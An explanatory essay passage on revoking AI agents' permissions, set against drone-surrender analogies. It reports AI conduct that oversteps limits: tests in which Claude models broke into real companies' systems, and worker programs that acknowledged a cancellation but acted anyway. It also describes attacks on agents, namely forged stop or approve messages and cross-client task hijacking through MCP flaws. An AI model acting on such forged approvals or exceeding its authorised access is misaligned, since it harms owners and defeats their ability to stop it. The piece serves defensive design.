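- **Cannot tell:** a service has not answered, the records conflict, or some part of the system cannot be inspected.

Waiting longer never changes the answer from "cannot tell" to "stopped" without new evidence. "Cannot tell" was also the accurate answer at Shejaiya when the battalion commander called the surviving hostage out.

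Zhu and Wang tested the method in 17 cases. In some, a worker program had already scheduled an action when the cancellation arrived, and it acknowledged the cancellation but attempted the action anyway. The action went through in both cases that used cancellation alone, and also when the ledger had retired the permission but the service had no fence. A service with a fence refused the action, even after a restart. All 17 cases ended as expected, but they ran on one local system, with harmless records in place of real effects and no outside company's services. The answer "stopped" could never be justified for a service that offers no way to inspect or block its work.

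Even "stopped" applies only to new effects. Stopping does not reverse an order that a service accepted before its fence took effect, or recall a delivery van that has already left.

Researchers have given revocation little attention. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. It found ways to grant and check permissions, but "almost none" to revoke them while an agent is running or let them expire. Only 72 works dealt with what authorises an agent to act on its stored information, and only 27 offered any way to undo changes.

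*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) covers 21 papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents. Most of the commercial agents let users edit or revoke a permission they have already given, but few of the research systems do. Even so, a revoke button in a settings page is not evidence that queued and delegated work stops when the owner uses it.

### Forged messages to stop or go ahead

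An outsider who can forge an owner's messages can stop an agent's work or approve an action the owner never wanted. In the July 2026 revision of MCP, a client can check on a long-running task, answer a question raised during the task, or cancel it. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the protocol no longer keeps sessions, so a task has no session to belong to.

*The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* (2026), by the security firm Mindgard, reports that the extension's published text doesn't require a server to check who is making a request about a task. An earlier design document had included the rule that "Servers MUST perform authentication and authorization checks on each task-related request". Mindgard thinks the omission was probably an accident.

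A server can follow the published text and still accept a cancellation from anyone who knows the task's identifier. It could also accept an outsider's "yes" when the agent asks its owner whether to send a payment. Developers can add the missing check that the sender is authorized, but not all of them will.

SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-52870* describes an earlier flaw in several versions of MCP's Python toolkit. On servers with an experimental feature turned on, any connected client could list, read and cancel other clients' tasks. It could also intercept questions from those tasks that were meant for someone else.

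When an agent cannot be sure who sent a message, it should usually need less proof to stop than to go ahead. The earlier rule for holding fire gives the threshold. If q is the probability that the message is genuine, d the cost of a needless delay and h the harm from acting without permission, the agent should stop when

q ≥ d / (d + h).

For a message to go ahead, the costs are reversed, and the agent should act only when

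q ≥ h / (d + h).

If acting without permission is 20 times as bad as a delay, the agent should stop when there is about a 5 percent chance that a message withdrawing permission is genuine, but should go ahead on a message granting permission only when the chance that it is genuine is at least 95 percent.

Commit-time authorization has the same asymmetry, because it refuses an action if even one of the parts needed for approval is missing. It also protects against forged approvals. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, all three unprotected services acted on forged statements, while the protected ones refused them because the signatures did not come from the right source.

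*Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* (Bucci, Caballero and Karp) recommends refusing an action when a check cannot be completed. It allows exceptions, such as emergency access, where refusal would do more harm than continuing, but says designers should justify each one in advance. In the formula, these are cases where d is larger than h. An agent halfway through restoring a hospital's records may be one such case.

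A rival could exploit the low threshold by sending a forged "stop" every few minutes, much as soldiers could keep pretending to surrender to a drone that cannot take prisoners. Mindgard's advice to verify every sender is right for cancellation commands, because a server can verify senders easily and a cancellation may throw away finished work. The low threshold makes more sense for a pause. If an unverified email tells an agent to stop a payment, the agent can hold the payment, ask the owner through a channel it trusts, and continue only after a verified reply.

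### Facts that no trusted source can report

All these checks enforce conditions that someone has declared and that a trusted source can report. To measure what happens beyond those conditions, Shu tested the system on 2,560 attacks written by another research group. It stopped every attack that broke a condition it was designed to check, but it let through 25 percent of the full set because those attacks exploited things it did not check, such as where a piece of data had come from. The other group's system, CONTINUITY, stopped all the attacks.

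Longer lists of conditions would help, but some changes produce no event that a service could record. Bucci and colleagues point out that revocation works well for distinct events, such as someone leaving a job, but poorly when a person gradually loses the capacity to make decisions.

Bucci and colleagues propose that agents track whether their owner is available and capable, using signs such as responsiveness and changes in normal behaviour. If the owner seemed impaired, the agent would continue only with actions he had approved for that situation, and would not treat new instructions as authoritative. Applied literally, this rule could let the agent disregard an instruction to stop. An agent should still pause if an apparently confused owner tells it to, since it may have misjudged him and a pause usually does little harm. The proposal leaves open who should have the authority to decide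 that an owner is impaired.

Designers can sometimes make such judgments unnecessary. In the tests where Claude models broke into real companies' systems, a gateway that allowed connections only to the exercise's own computers would have blocked the attacks regardless of what the models believed.

A list of that kind cannot handle surrender, because the same soldier can be a lawful target one moment and protected the next. Suppose an engineer gives an armed drone a commit-time check. The rules of engagement could supply the grant, and the binding could tie the strike to one vehicle. The premise would be that the crew is still fighting, and the only evidence for that may come from the software that interprets the drone's camera. If that software misses raised hands and reports that the crew is fighting, the check will pass. A valid signature would show which program made the report, but not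 whether the report was true.

The drone also cannot keep the facts from changing while it acts. A database can lock a ticket for the few milliseconds between checking an approval and making the change, but a soldier can surrender while a missile is in the air.
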